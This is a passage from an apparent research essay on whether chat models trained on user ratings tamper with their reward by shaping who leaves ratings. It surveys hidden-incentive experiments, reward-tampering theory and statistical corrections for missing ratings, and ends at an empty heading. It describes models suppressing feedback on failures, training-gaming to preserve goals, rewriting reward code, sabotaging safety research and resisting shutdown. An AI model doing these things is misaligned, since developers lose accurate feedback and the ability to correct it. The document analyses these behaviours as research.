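Xiu and colleagues also calculate how far such departures would distort a survey of active users. Let s be the true share of satisfied users, p the chance that a satisfied user returns in the next period, and Δp the amount by which that chance is lower for a dissatisfied user. N is the number of users active in the previous period, and N′ is the number who come back after being away. The survey overstates satisfaction by

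sΔp(1 − s) / (p − Δp + sΔp + N′/N)

If the number of active users is roughly steady, p + N′/N is close to 1, and the formula simplifies to

sΔp(1 − s) / (1 − (1 − s)Δp)

Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 70% of satisfied users return but only 40% of dissatisfied ones do, so Δp is 0.3. That leaves 420 satisfied and 160 dissatisfied users. Another 300 people come back after a break, 180 of them satisfied and 120 not. The survey now covers 880 users, of whom 600, or 68%, are satisfied, although the true share is 60%.

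The gap of 0.3 is only an illustration. The largest gap the researchers measured was 0.032, which would change the survey's result from 60% to 60.8%. An error that small would hardly matter in a single survey. The measured gap also faded within days, so many of these users had probably just put off their next request.

The same study's evidence on new users suggests a larger effect over months. In their first month, new users' requests had an average perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model) 30% higher than those of established users. Over six months the difference nearly disappeared. Some people had learned to make requests the assistant could handle, and others had given up. Requests from people who soon stopped using the assistant had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. The assistant was almost three times as likely to fail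 on high-perplexity requests as on low-perplexity ones, so its apparent success rate would rise as the high-perplexity requests disappeared, even if the assistant never changed.

Departures and adaptation both change the mix of situations, x, in which a model trained on ratings gets rated. Suppose 60% of users like a chatty tone and 40% dislike it, and those who dislike it are more likely to leave. The next set of ratings comes from a group that likes chattiness more, so the next version is chattier, and more of the remaining critics leave. The process could settle at a model that nearly all its users like and that most of the original critics have abandoned. Correctly accounting for users who see an output but don't rate it would not prevent this, because people who have left see no outputs.

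### Drifting into an effect or exploiting it

In all of these examples the model changes its future data, but nothing in its training rewards it for doing so. Each round of training fits the model to the latest ratings, and the changes to later data are a side effect. A model that was rewarded for those changes could do more harm, because it might learn to drive away harsh raters or keep the users who click most.

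Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. It isn't always bad. For example, a collision warning system should make collisions rarer. The researchers distinguish three things that one could mean by saying that a learner has an incentive to cause such a shift:

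- The incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is revealed if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually does behave that way.

Developers might judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Driving away users who are hard to predict would improve its accuracy, so there is an incentive to do so. If training scores each prediction separately and ignores which users return, this incentive is hidden. If training takes account of who returns, the incentive is revealed, but the recommender may still not act on it because working out how to drive people away is too difficult.

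A chatbot trained on ratings may have two kinds of incentive to influence which replies get rated. When a farewell makes a user more likely to rate that same reply, the reward comes with the reply, so ordinary training reveals the incentive. When an irritating reply makes a harsh critic leave, the benefit comes later, in the ratings of other replies. Training that scores each reply only by its own rating hides this second incentive, but the model may still drive critics away by accident, because hiding an incentive doesn't prevent the behaviour.

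### Unit tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests in which a learner that can discover an incentive is almost certain to pursue it. One is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Reward | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

A learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has found the incentive to improve its future situation and fails the test.

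In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A learner that guesses above 0.5 gives up accuracy now to make its later task easier.

Learners passed both tests almost every time under ordinary training. They often failed when an outer loop also selected among them as they trained. This loop, called population-based training, runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Failures were especially common in large populations with frequent selection. The reward and the training of each learner were the same as before.

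The outer loop favors learners whose earlier actions made their current task easier. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from its last move, so it can score well when selection happens, and its copies inherit the habit of cooperating. Selection can favor cooperation without taking future results into account, because a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can also reveal the incentive without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time because its past and present moves were correlated. This happened only when the researchers chose the starting conditions to make it possible.

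Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer helps a learner get selected. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced this unwanted cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

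Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which a recommender chose articles for ten types of user. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that kind of article, and users whose interests matched what they saw became more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and their users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. Swapping had no significant effect on these changes, and without population-based training it mostly slowed learning. The researchers suggest that the copies of the environment had grown too different from one another, so behaviour suited to one no longer suited the next.

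The simulation was crude, and the researchers had built in the shifts in users' interests and loyalty. Users also changed without an outer loop, but more slowly. So the experiment is evidence only that selecting among learners can speed up a drift that would happen anyway, and that a remedy that works in a toy problem may fail once users have changed.

### Choosing which version to release

AI companies also select among models. They often try new versions on live users before deciding what to release, as Meta did with its chatbots and OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. If reaction rates influence the decision and the company builds the next version from the one it chose, it is running an outer loop of selection.

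This loop can reveal an incentive that was hidden during training. Suppose a developer has made training indifferent to the response rate. Two versions of the model are equally good, but one happens to use more farewells and so gets more hearts. If the developer releases the version with more hearts, it selects for eliciting feedback, even though training didn't. This can happen without any long-term effect on users, because the extra hearts appear during the test itself.

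The loop is probably too weak to produce elaborate strategies. Krueger and colleagues' learners failed most often when populations were large and selection was frequent, whereas a company may compare only a few versions at a time. Picking the best of four versions every week for a year provides at most 104 bits of information, two for each of the 52 choices. That is enough to spread habits some versions already have by accident, but a model can learn far more from training on millions of conversations. The loop becomes stronger if engineers study why a version won and build the same feature into later ones, or if they automate the search for better versions.

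A randomised test also removes one of the advantages that Krueger and colleagues' learners had, which was that each kept an environment shaped by its own past behaviour. In a live test, every version starts with a random group of users, so a version can't benefit from having already trained its users to be generous unless it does so during the test. A one-day test would be too short to catch most users leaving, but a month-long test might not be, and if the company counted thumbs-up per active user, it would reward a version for losing its harshest critics. The company could avoid this by counting everyone originally assigned to each version, including those who left.

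Comparing this month's reactions with last month's is riskier, because users of the later version have already adapted to the earlier ones. Moving users between versions every day would resemble context swapping, and might fail for a similar reason if the versions had already attracted different users or led them to form different habits.

### Models that behave differently during training

A model can affect whether users rate its outputs without behaving differently in training. Some researchers worry that a model could have a goal its developer would want to remove, and could act as the developer wants during training so that the goal survives. That model would have to distinguish training from ordinary use and treat them differently. A model that has learned to say goodbye needs to do neither, because it says goodbye wherever this has earned hearts, whether or not anyone will train on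 the conversation. When a company trains on live use, as Cursor does, there may be no separate training situation to recognise.

If a model understood that its developer discards unrated outputs and was trying to preserve a habit, it could in principle avoid ratings whenever it showed that habit. Composer's invalid tool calls had a similar effect but didn't require a plan. To show that a model was protecting a habit on purpose, researchers would need evidence that it avoids ratings more when it believes they will be used to change it.

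## Is influencing the response rate a form of reward tampering?

A model that discourages users from complaining about its failures can be tampering with its reward, even if every rating it receives is sincere, while a model that asks whether a repair worked usually is not. The difference depends partly on what the developer was relying on when it chose to train on ratings, and partly on where the model's gain in reward comes from.

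### Three ways to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use "reward process" for everything that turns an agent's behaviour into a score. It includes the reward function (usually a computer program), the information that goes into it, and any means by which users can correct it. An agent tampers when it influences this process inappropriately, so that a high score no longer goes with doing the intended task. It can do so in three ways:

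- It can change the reward function itself. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
- It can influence the feedback that trains or updates the reward function. In a hypothetical example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer writes one of its own, after which it always receives the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues treat this "feedback tampering" as a special case of changing the reward function.
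- It can manipulate the reward function's inputs. A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

The definition excludes gaming, in which an agent leaves the process alone but earns a high score for something the reward function wrongly rewards. If raters overvalue long answers, a model that writes long answers is gaming their ratings.

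Everitt and colleagues use the developer's assumptions to say when influence on the reward function is inappropriate. The developer expects certain conditions to hold and, if they do, expects the reward function to end up matching the intended one. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of those conditions fail. In their example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial reward function wrongly rewards it for rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. The developer assumes that the agent will not walk around the user, so an agent that takes a detour has tampered, even without altering anything or deceiving anyone.

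A chatbot that discourages complaints does something similar. If the developer trains a reward model on the ratings, the missing complaints leave the reward model's errors uncorrected, so this is feedback tampering. If the ratings serve directly as scores, they are inputs to the reward function, and whether this is tampering depends on whether the chatbot has changed how users' opinions translate into ratings. Everitt and colleagues count such a change as tampering only when it goes beyond what the designer intended to allow. A robot that turns its head also changes the input to its reward function, but this isn't tampering because its designer expected it.

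They also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If the algorithm's intended task is to show people useful content, they would call this tampering, even though the likes are real.

### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues find possible incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains in detail. The diagram has one kind of node for the agent's decisions, another for what the agent is trained to maximise, and a third for everything else. Arrows show what can affect what. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward.

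If the diagram contains no such chain, there is no incentive. If it does contain one, *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces an incentive, but other sets may not.

When a chatbot is trained on ratings, its reply can affect the score through the user's opinion or through whether the user rates it at all. The developer wants training to work through the user's opinion, but the second path exists whenever wording affects who submits a rating. An output's expected score is c + e(m − c), where e is the probability that it gets rated, m is its mean rating, and c is the value assigned to silence. When m equals c, wording can still affect the response rate, but the model has no incentive to change it.

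The diagrams also show when seeking feedback is benign. If feedback can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. An assistant that asks "Did that work?" so it can try again meets this condition, as long as the user's answer isn't also its score. Everitt and colleagues point out that even then, an agent could go too far and interrogate people to learn their preferences.

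An incentive of this kind differs from an intention. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an incentive exists if the best policies would benefit from controlling something, while intention concerns why the agent chose its policy. A chatbot can respond to an incentive to say goodbye without intending to attract hearts.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it, and defines two properties that a good learning process would have.

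A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function it learns depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. It is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it learns on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

In their example, a child will take up whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child whose goal is banking, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child whose goal is medicine.

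- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals the same answer.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.

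Armstrong and colleagues simulated this in a small grid where an agent could visit either parent, collect money or pick up a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 per move. When the agent could predict with certainty that the mother would say "banker", it still detoured to ask her, because only her actual answer could make banking its goal. It scored 9.5, while an agent that treated her opinion as settled went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. That left it with a goal halfway between the two careers, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by that goal. By the correct goal it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. Detouring to ask the mother and avoiding both parents closely resemble eliciting and suppressing feedback.

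Suppose a developer judges one kind of code fix by the average rating from users who received it. Half of these users would rate it +1 and half −1. The assistant chooses whom to ask for a rating, and the developer doesn't adjust for that choice. If the assistant can't tell pleased users from displeased ones, the expected average is 0 whomever it asks. Under these definitions, the process is then unriggable but still influenceable, because the choice of users affects the actual average. With thousands of ratings, that effect would be negligible.

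But if the assistant can see whose tests passed, it can ask only those users for ratings and push the average towards +1, so the process is riggable. Discouraging the other users from rating would work too. If the developer counts every missing rating as a fixed score, the assistant can raise the result without being selective, just by asking more people whenever the average rating is above that score.

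The farewells from Meta's chatbot are a less obvious case. The reward model had learned from hearts users had already given, so the new farewells came too late to affect it. The chatbot was gaming a reward function that overvalued farewells. This could become rigging if Meta trained the next reward model on the hearts those farewells attracted, and that model credited the hearts to the rest of the reply.

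Riggability is also an easy condition to meet. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Calling a process riggable means that a model could steer what it learns, but doesn't show that the model has done so.

### Rewards that exist whether or not anyone sees them

Monitored Markov decision processes, introduced earlier, separate the reward an action earns from what the agent sees of it. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) add a monitor to the usual reinforcement learning set-up, a separate process that determines what the agent sees of each reward. The monitor has its own states, can subtract reward when the agent uses it and may alter the reward it shows.

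After each action, the monitor shows the agent either a number or the symbol ⊥, which stands for an unobserved reward. If the monitor is truthful, any number it shows is the true reward. The agent's task is to maximise the total true reward, including the rewards it never sees. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is just as bad as if the owner had been watching, even if the floor dries before anyone returns.

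*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts one step from the small coin. It sees a coin's value only after pressing a button that turns on monitoring, which carries a penalty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small coin is worth 1 and the large one, four steps away, is worth 10. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and monitoring reduces the reward by 1 per step. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent can press the button before it sets off. The large coin is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 without monitoring. Monitoring for four steps subtracts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44, which leaves 3.85.

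| Plan | True value | Value if unseen rewards count as 0 | Value if the agent assumes that unseen coins are worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coin, no monitoring | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Large coin, no monitoring | 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Small coin, monitoring | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Large coin, monitoring | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 |

The best plan is to fetch the large coin without monitoring. An agent that counts unseen rewards as 0 accepts the penalty for monitoring every time so that its reward is observed. An optimistic agent, which assumes that anything untested is excellent, takes the small coin forever because it never observes the reward that would correct its estimate.

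*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* tested several ways of handling unseen rewards on three small grids. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.2 for each monitored step, and in two of the grids some cells carried a penalty of 10. The agent could request monitoring directly in two grids, but had to use a button in the third.

An agent that counted unseen rewards as 0 sought monitoring for the reward at the goal and walked through the penalty cells unmonitored. An agent that learned only from rewards it saw requested monitoring whenever it could, and in the button grid it moved at random while monitoring was off. Agents that kept separate estimates for the task and for monitoring solved the first two grids but not the button grid. Only an agent that filled in the missing rewards with a learned reward model found the best policy in all three.

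The agent that crossed the penalty cells did harm even though every reward it saw was accurate. Accurate ratings alone therefore don't show that a chatbot is learning the right thing, because it may be avoiding ratings on its failures.

The reward model succeeded under conditions that chatbots rarely meet. The agent could eventually see every kind of reward, and whether monitoring was on did not depend on the size of the reward. Chatbot users, however, often decide whether to rate an answer based on what they think of it.

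### Rewards that nobody can ever see

Some outcomes may never receive feedback, and *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recommends assuming the worst about them. In its example, gold bars lie above the agent, a snake lies to its right, and something it can never observe, either a snake or a treasure chest, lies to its left. After enough attempts without seeing the result, the agent rules out going left. It may miss the treasure, but no policy could have learned that the treasure was there.

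The paper's algorithm spends some episodes trying to observe missing rewards and the rest acting on what it knows. It has the first guarantee for this setting that covers a finite amount of experience. With high probability, the agent performs close to the policy with the best worst-case performance on all but a limited number of steps. That limit is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing an observable reward, so if the chance falls from 20% to 2%, the limit becomes ten times larger. In tests on 48 benchmark environments, the algorithm beat the previous best method in 43 and matched it in five.

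The algorithm assumes the worst only about actions whose rewards it has never seen despite repeated attempts. Unlike a rule that scores every unrated reply at the minimum, it would not count one user's silence against a reply that others had rated. But it relies on counting how often it has tried each action in each situation, and a chatbot seldom writes exactly the same reply twice.

Larger models have to generalise, which can also go wrong. Mohammedalamen and Bowling placed cacti only in the half of a room where their plant-watering robot saw no rewards. The robot so never saw the penalty for watering cacti, and it watered them about as often as it watered ordinary plants.

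### The argument, and a test

The case for calling influence on the response rate tampering has four premises:

1. The developer treats ratings as evidence of quality and relies on the model not to affect who gives them.
2. The model's behaviour does affect who gives them.
3. Training reinforces the behaviour because of that effect, and not because the work is better.
4. Gaining reward by upsetting something the developer relied on is tampering.

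Developers don't always rely on the model in this way. Cursor designed Tab's reward to teach the model when to show nothing, so withholding a suggestion doesn't violate the developer's assumptions. Whether a model affects who responds can be measured, and Meta's randomised test is the best evidence that training can change the response rate. It is harder to show why training reinforced a habit, because happier users also click more. The last premise depends partly on how "tampering" is defined, since someone could reserve the word for interference with code or records.

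The strongest objection is that asking for feedback and declining to act are often good service. A technician should ask whether the repair held, and a coding agent should ask what an ambiguous request means before it edits anything. In research on monitored decision processes, seeking feedback is part of the agent's task. Parisi and colleagues, for example, suggest that a household robot should try new things while its owner is home to judge them and be cautious when alone. If every action that changed the number of ratings were tampering, a helpful answer that prompted a thumbs-up would be tampering too.

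This objection shows that the behaviour alone does not determine whether it is reward tampering. A better test is to compare the behaviour with a plain alternative on v, the average rating an interaction would get if every user involved rated it honestly. If the behaviour raises v, it is at least partly a service to users, but if it raises only the training score, the model gains only by changing which ratings exist.

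| Behaviour | Effect on v | Source of any gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a farewell that users don't value but that prompts more ratings | None | Response rate |
| Answering vaguely when an honest attempt would have helped | Down | Response rate |
| Asking whether a fix worked, and trying again if it didn't | Up | Better service |
| Asking for a rating only when the tests have passed | None | Response rate |
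| Withholding a code suggestion that the user would have rejected | Up | Better service |

Gains that come only from influencing the response rate deserve to be called tampering when ratings of the model's outputs feed back into its training and the developer was relying on them as a fair sample. Cursor Composer's broken tool calls meet this standard, because they kept failures out of its training data and left users no better off.

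Many real cases will be mixed. Suppose a farewell raises the response rate from 2% to 6% and also pleases people slightly, raising the mean rating from 0.20 to 0.22. If a missing rating counts as 0, the expected score rises from 0.0040 to 0.0132. At the old response rate it would have risen only to 0.0044, so the improvement in users' opinions accounts for about 4% of the gain. The test is hard to apply in practice because v includes the opinions of people who left no rating.

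### Do small exploits lead to worse ones?

An extra goodbye does little harm in itself, but it would matter more if learning one exploit made a model more likely to use others. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment at Anthropic, trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, beginning with flattery about politics. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 attempts.

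Two studies from 2025 found that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also misbehaved in other ways. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating in small tasks, such as writing poems that exploited a flawed grading rule. The models went on to cheat in new settings and, when given a choice, preferred less knowledgeable graders. One of them, GPT-4.1, also encouraged harmful acts and tried to avoid being shut down. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. It learned to cheat, and in tests it also tried to sabotage safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

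The preference for less knowledgeable graders is the finding closest to influencing who leaves a rating. But the evidence applies only weakly to farewells. In both 2025 studies, the models learned from examples or descriptions of plain cheating, whereas nothing about a friendly goodbye marks it as an exploit. That difference probably matters, because MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Their experiments are closer to a coding agent that hides its failures than to a chatbot that says goodbye too often.

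The simulation by Williams and colleagues is a closer match in one respect, because its models learned from user feedback. Standard tests showed no sign that the manipulation had spread to other behaviour, but they also failed to detect the manipulation itself, so the result is only weak evidence that it had not spread.

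## Can a developer detect it from the data?

Suppose users rate 1% of a chatbot's answers, and 80% of those ratings are thumbs-up. From these figures alone, the share of all answers that satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.8%. To narrow that range, a developer needs information from outside the ratings, such as feedback from users who would normally stay silent. Detecting whether the model influences the response rate is a separate task, and in some ways easier, because the developer can count how many ratings arrive.

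### What the ratings leave open

The economist Charles Manski developed the bounds behind this range. They split the share of satisfied users, q, into a part from those who rate and a part from those who don't:

q = (share who rate × share of them satisfied) + (share silent × share of them satisfied)

If 1% of users give ratings and 80% of those users are satisfied, they contribute 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 to q, the share of all users who are satisfied. The other 99% stay silent, and anywhere from none to all of them could be satisfied, so q lies between 0.008 and 0.998. The width of this range always equals the share of users who stay silent, however many ratings the developer collects.

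*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this reasoning to an American election poll that reached 1,532 voters, about 1.4% of those it tried to contact. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, and the usual margin of error would be 2.5 points. If the pollster knows nothing about the people who didn't respond, the best estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Even an unlimited number of respondents would not change that margin if the response rate stayed the same.

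Assumptions about the silent majority can shrink the margin a great deal. If between 30% and 70% of non-respondents support Trump, it falls to 19.7 points. For a chatbot, it is more natural to make an assumption about how readily different users respond. Let r₊ be the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied one does. If users rate honestly, then

true odds of satisfaction = odds among raters × r₋/r₊

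If 80% of ratings are positive, satisfied raters outnumber dissatisfied ones 4 to 1. If neither satisfied nor dissatisfied users are more than three times as likely to respond as the other group, the true share of satisfied users is between 57% and 92%. If the limit is ten times, the range is 29% to 98%. The estimate depends heavily on the ratio of the two response rates, which can't be determined from the ratings and which the model may be able to change.

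Randomly assigning users to two versions of the model doesn't solve this problem. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, point out that missing outcomes in effect undo the random assignment, because the people who respond to one version may differ from those who respond to the other. The range of possible differences between two versions is as wide as their two separate ranges combined. If version A has the figures above, and version B gets ratings on 1.2% of answers, of which 85% are positive, then the share of users B satisfied could be up to 99 percentage points higher or lower than A's. But B's response rate was certainly higher in the test, and with enough users the developer can rule out chance as the explanation.

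### Weighting the ratings that arrive

Inverse propensity weighting, which recommender systems have used for years, gives each rating a weight of 1/e, where e is the response rate for that kind of output. If users rate 2% of cooking answers, each of those ratings stands for 50 answers. With N outputs in total, the estimate of average opinion is

(1/N) × the sum of R·F/e over all outputs

Unrated outputs have R = 0, so they add nothing to the sum. An output gets a rating with probability e, and its average rating is then m, so the response rate cancels out and the output's expected contribution is e × m/e = m. If the users who rate each output have the same average opinion of it as those who saw it but didn't rate it, m equals v, the average rating that all its users would give, and the estimate is unbiased.

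This works in the earlier example, where users rated 10% of coding answers and 2% of cooking answers regardless of quality. Counting each of the 45 thumbs-up for coding ten times and each of the 7 for cooking fifty times gives 800 good answers out of 1,000, which is correct.

The method needs accurate response rates, a condition that *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024) states formally. When users' satisfaction affects whether they rate an answer, accurate rates for each topic aren't enough. In the other version of the example, users rated 2% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and weighting by topic gave an estimate of 33% when the truth was 80%. If the developer had known the rate for good answers, weighting the 16 thumbs-up by 1/0.02 would have given the correct number of good answers, 800. But measuring that rate requires knowing which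 of the unrated answers were good.

A model can also defeat the method by making users very unlikely to rate some kinds of answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers in a month, of which 10,000 are evasive. Users rate only 0.01% of the evasive ones, so the developer can expect one rating, with a weight of 10,000. If 30% of users are satisfied with evasive answers, these answers should add 3 points to the overall satisfaction score. But about three times in four, none of them gets a thumbs-up and they add nothing. Otherwise, they usually get one thumbs-up, which adds 10 points. The estimate is right on average, but any single month's figure could be badly wrong.

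Engineers often cap the weights to limit this instability. With a cap of 1,000, the evasive answers would add an average of 0.3 points instead of 3. If ratings ran from −1 to +1, the cap would likewise reduce how much dissatisfaction with these answers counted, so the correction would again understate the failures that drew the fewest ratings. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists capping as one of several partial solutions and describes setting suitable response rates as a remaining major challenge.

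If a type of output has a response rate of zero, the data contain no examples of it to reweight. Cursor's filter removed every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so reweighting the remaining examples could not have recovered those failures.

### Combining predictions with weights

Doubly robust estimation starts with a predicted rating g for every output and then uses the real ratings to correct the predictions:

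(1/N) × the sum of [g + R·(F − g)/e]

*Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) gives the general result that the estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the response rates are accurate. When the predictions are accurate, the correction averages zero even if the response rates are wrong. Accurate response rates let the correction remove any error in the predictions.

This protects against a mistake in one part, but both parts can be wrong when users' decisions to rate depend on how satisfied they are. Suppose the developer of the coding and cooking assistant predicts ratings from the average for each topic, and estimates response rates by topic too. When dissatisfied users respond ten times as often as satisfied ones, the predictions are 47% and 19%. The correction averages zero because these predictions match the raters' averages exactly, so the estimate is again 33%.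 Coppock and colleagues note that doubly robust methods typically assume that outcomes are missing at random.

The economist James Heckman's 1979 selection model does not make that assumption. It has one equation for whether a person responds and another for the outcome, and it allows the unrecorded influences on the two to be correlated. For example, people who are more likely to rate than their records suggest may also be unhappier than their records suggest. The model estimates this correlation and adjusts for it. Coppock and colleagues explain that this requires either strong assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationships or a variable that affects whether people respond but has no direct effect on the outcome. A rating request that the product shows at random is a better choice for this variable than a chatbot's farewell, which may change users' opinions as well as their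 willingness to click.

### Using knowledge of how people rate

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to correct for selective rating by giving their statistical model rough information about how users respond. They tested this in the simulation described earlier. A program sorted the questions into 18 topics and discarded about half of the answers because their questions didn't fit any topic well. For each topic, the simulation drew a response rate between 2% and 12% for satisfied users, and multiplied it by a second drawn number to get the rate for dissatisfied users. The estimation methods received only the number of answers, ratings and thumbs-up for each topic.

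Those counts give two equations for three unknowns. The share of answers with a thumbs-up is q·r₊, and the share with a thumbs-down is (1 − q)·r₋. A developer can pick almost any value of q and find response rates to match. If 0.8% of answers get a thumbs-up and 0.2% a thumbs-down, as in the example that opened this section, all four rows below fit exactly.

| Satisfied users (q) | Response rate if satisfied (r₊) | Response rate if dissatisfied (r₋) |
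|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.67% | 0.29% |
| 50% | 1.60% | 0.40% |
| 80% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 4.00% |

Morandi and Viswanathan's preferred method starts by assuming that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with a fairly wide margin of error on both figures. It makes no such assumption about the quality of the answers. The table below shows how far each estimate was from the true share of good answers, in percentage points.

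| Largest possible ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Plain average | Weighting by topic | With knowledge of how users respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The informed method's error stays between 4 and 13 points. The paper's abstract reports errors of 25 to 43 points for the plain average, but the detailed results include one of only 2.5. That error occurred when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, and the informed method did much worse there because it corrected for a bias that didn't exist. At a maximum ratio of ten, more elaborate statistical models without the extra knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points. In 50 repetitions, the informed method's 95% interval always contained the true value, though the interval was typically 40 points wide.

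The test favoured the method, because its assumed response rate for satisfied users, 7%, was exactly the middle of the range the simulation drew from. A real developer would have to get such figures from somewhere, and Morandi and Viswanathan suggest reading them off a dashboard by assuming that about half of users are satisfied. The ratio r₋/r₊ is then the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. They argue that this shortcut loses little accuracy if true satisfaction is between 30% and 70%, and that no commercial product is likely to fall outside that range. But the deployed system they cite had 34% positive ratings and an estimated quality of 83%. The shortcut would put its ratio at about 1.9, while those two figures together imply about 9.5.

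When a model influences its own ratings, the simulation's more serious limitation is that nothing in it adapts. Morandi and Viswanathan expect how users respond to stay the same from one model version to the next, as long as the rating buttons do. But a model can change how users respond without changing the buttons. In the earlier apology example, half of the users were pleased, and the apology changed the ratings from 10 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down to 10 of each. Before the apology, a developer who correctly assumed a ratio of five would correctly calculate that 50% of users were satisfied. Afterwards, the same correction would give 83%, while the plain average would have risen from 17% to the correct 50%.

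### Counting silence as a bad sign

Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, used missing ratings to compare sellers on the shopping site eBay. More than 99% of a typical seller's ratings were positive, which made it hard to tell good sellers from bad ones. Unhappy buyers often left no rating, partly because a negative one could lead to unpleasant exchanges with the seller. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided each seller's number of positive ratings by the seller's total number of transactions, rated or not. This measure averaged about 64% and varied far more between sellers.

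The new measure contained information about quality. People who had bought from a seller with a low share were less likely to buy on eBay again. In an experiment, eBay moved sellers with a high share up the search results for randomly chosen users, and those users were more likely to return.

In the notation used here, the share is q·r₊. It ranks sellers correctly if r₊, the chance that a satisfied buyer leaves a rating, is about the same for every seller. The developer doesn't need to know r₊. Assuming it is the same is reasonable when sellers have little control over it and eBay doesn't show the share to buyers, but it's a bad assumption for a chatbot trained on ratings. Meta's heart rate is the same measure with hearts instead of thumbs-up, and it rose when the chatbot learned to say goodbye.

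The eBay study is more useful for learning how to check a measure than for choosing one. Nosko and Tadelis compared their measure with whether buyers came back, which is information from outside the rating system. A chatbot's developer could also compare a measure with whether users return, although people may return because they depend on the product or have no alternative.

### Asking for ratings at random

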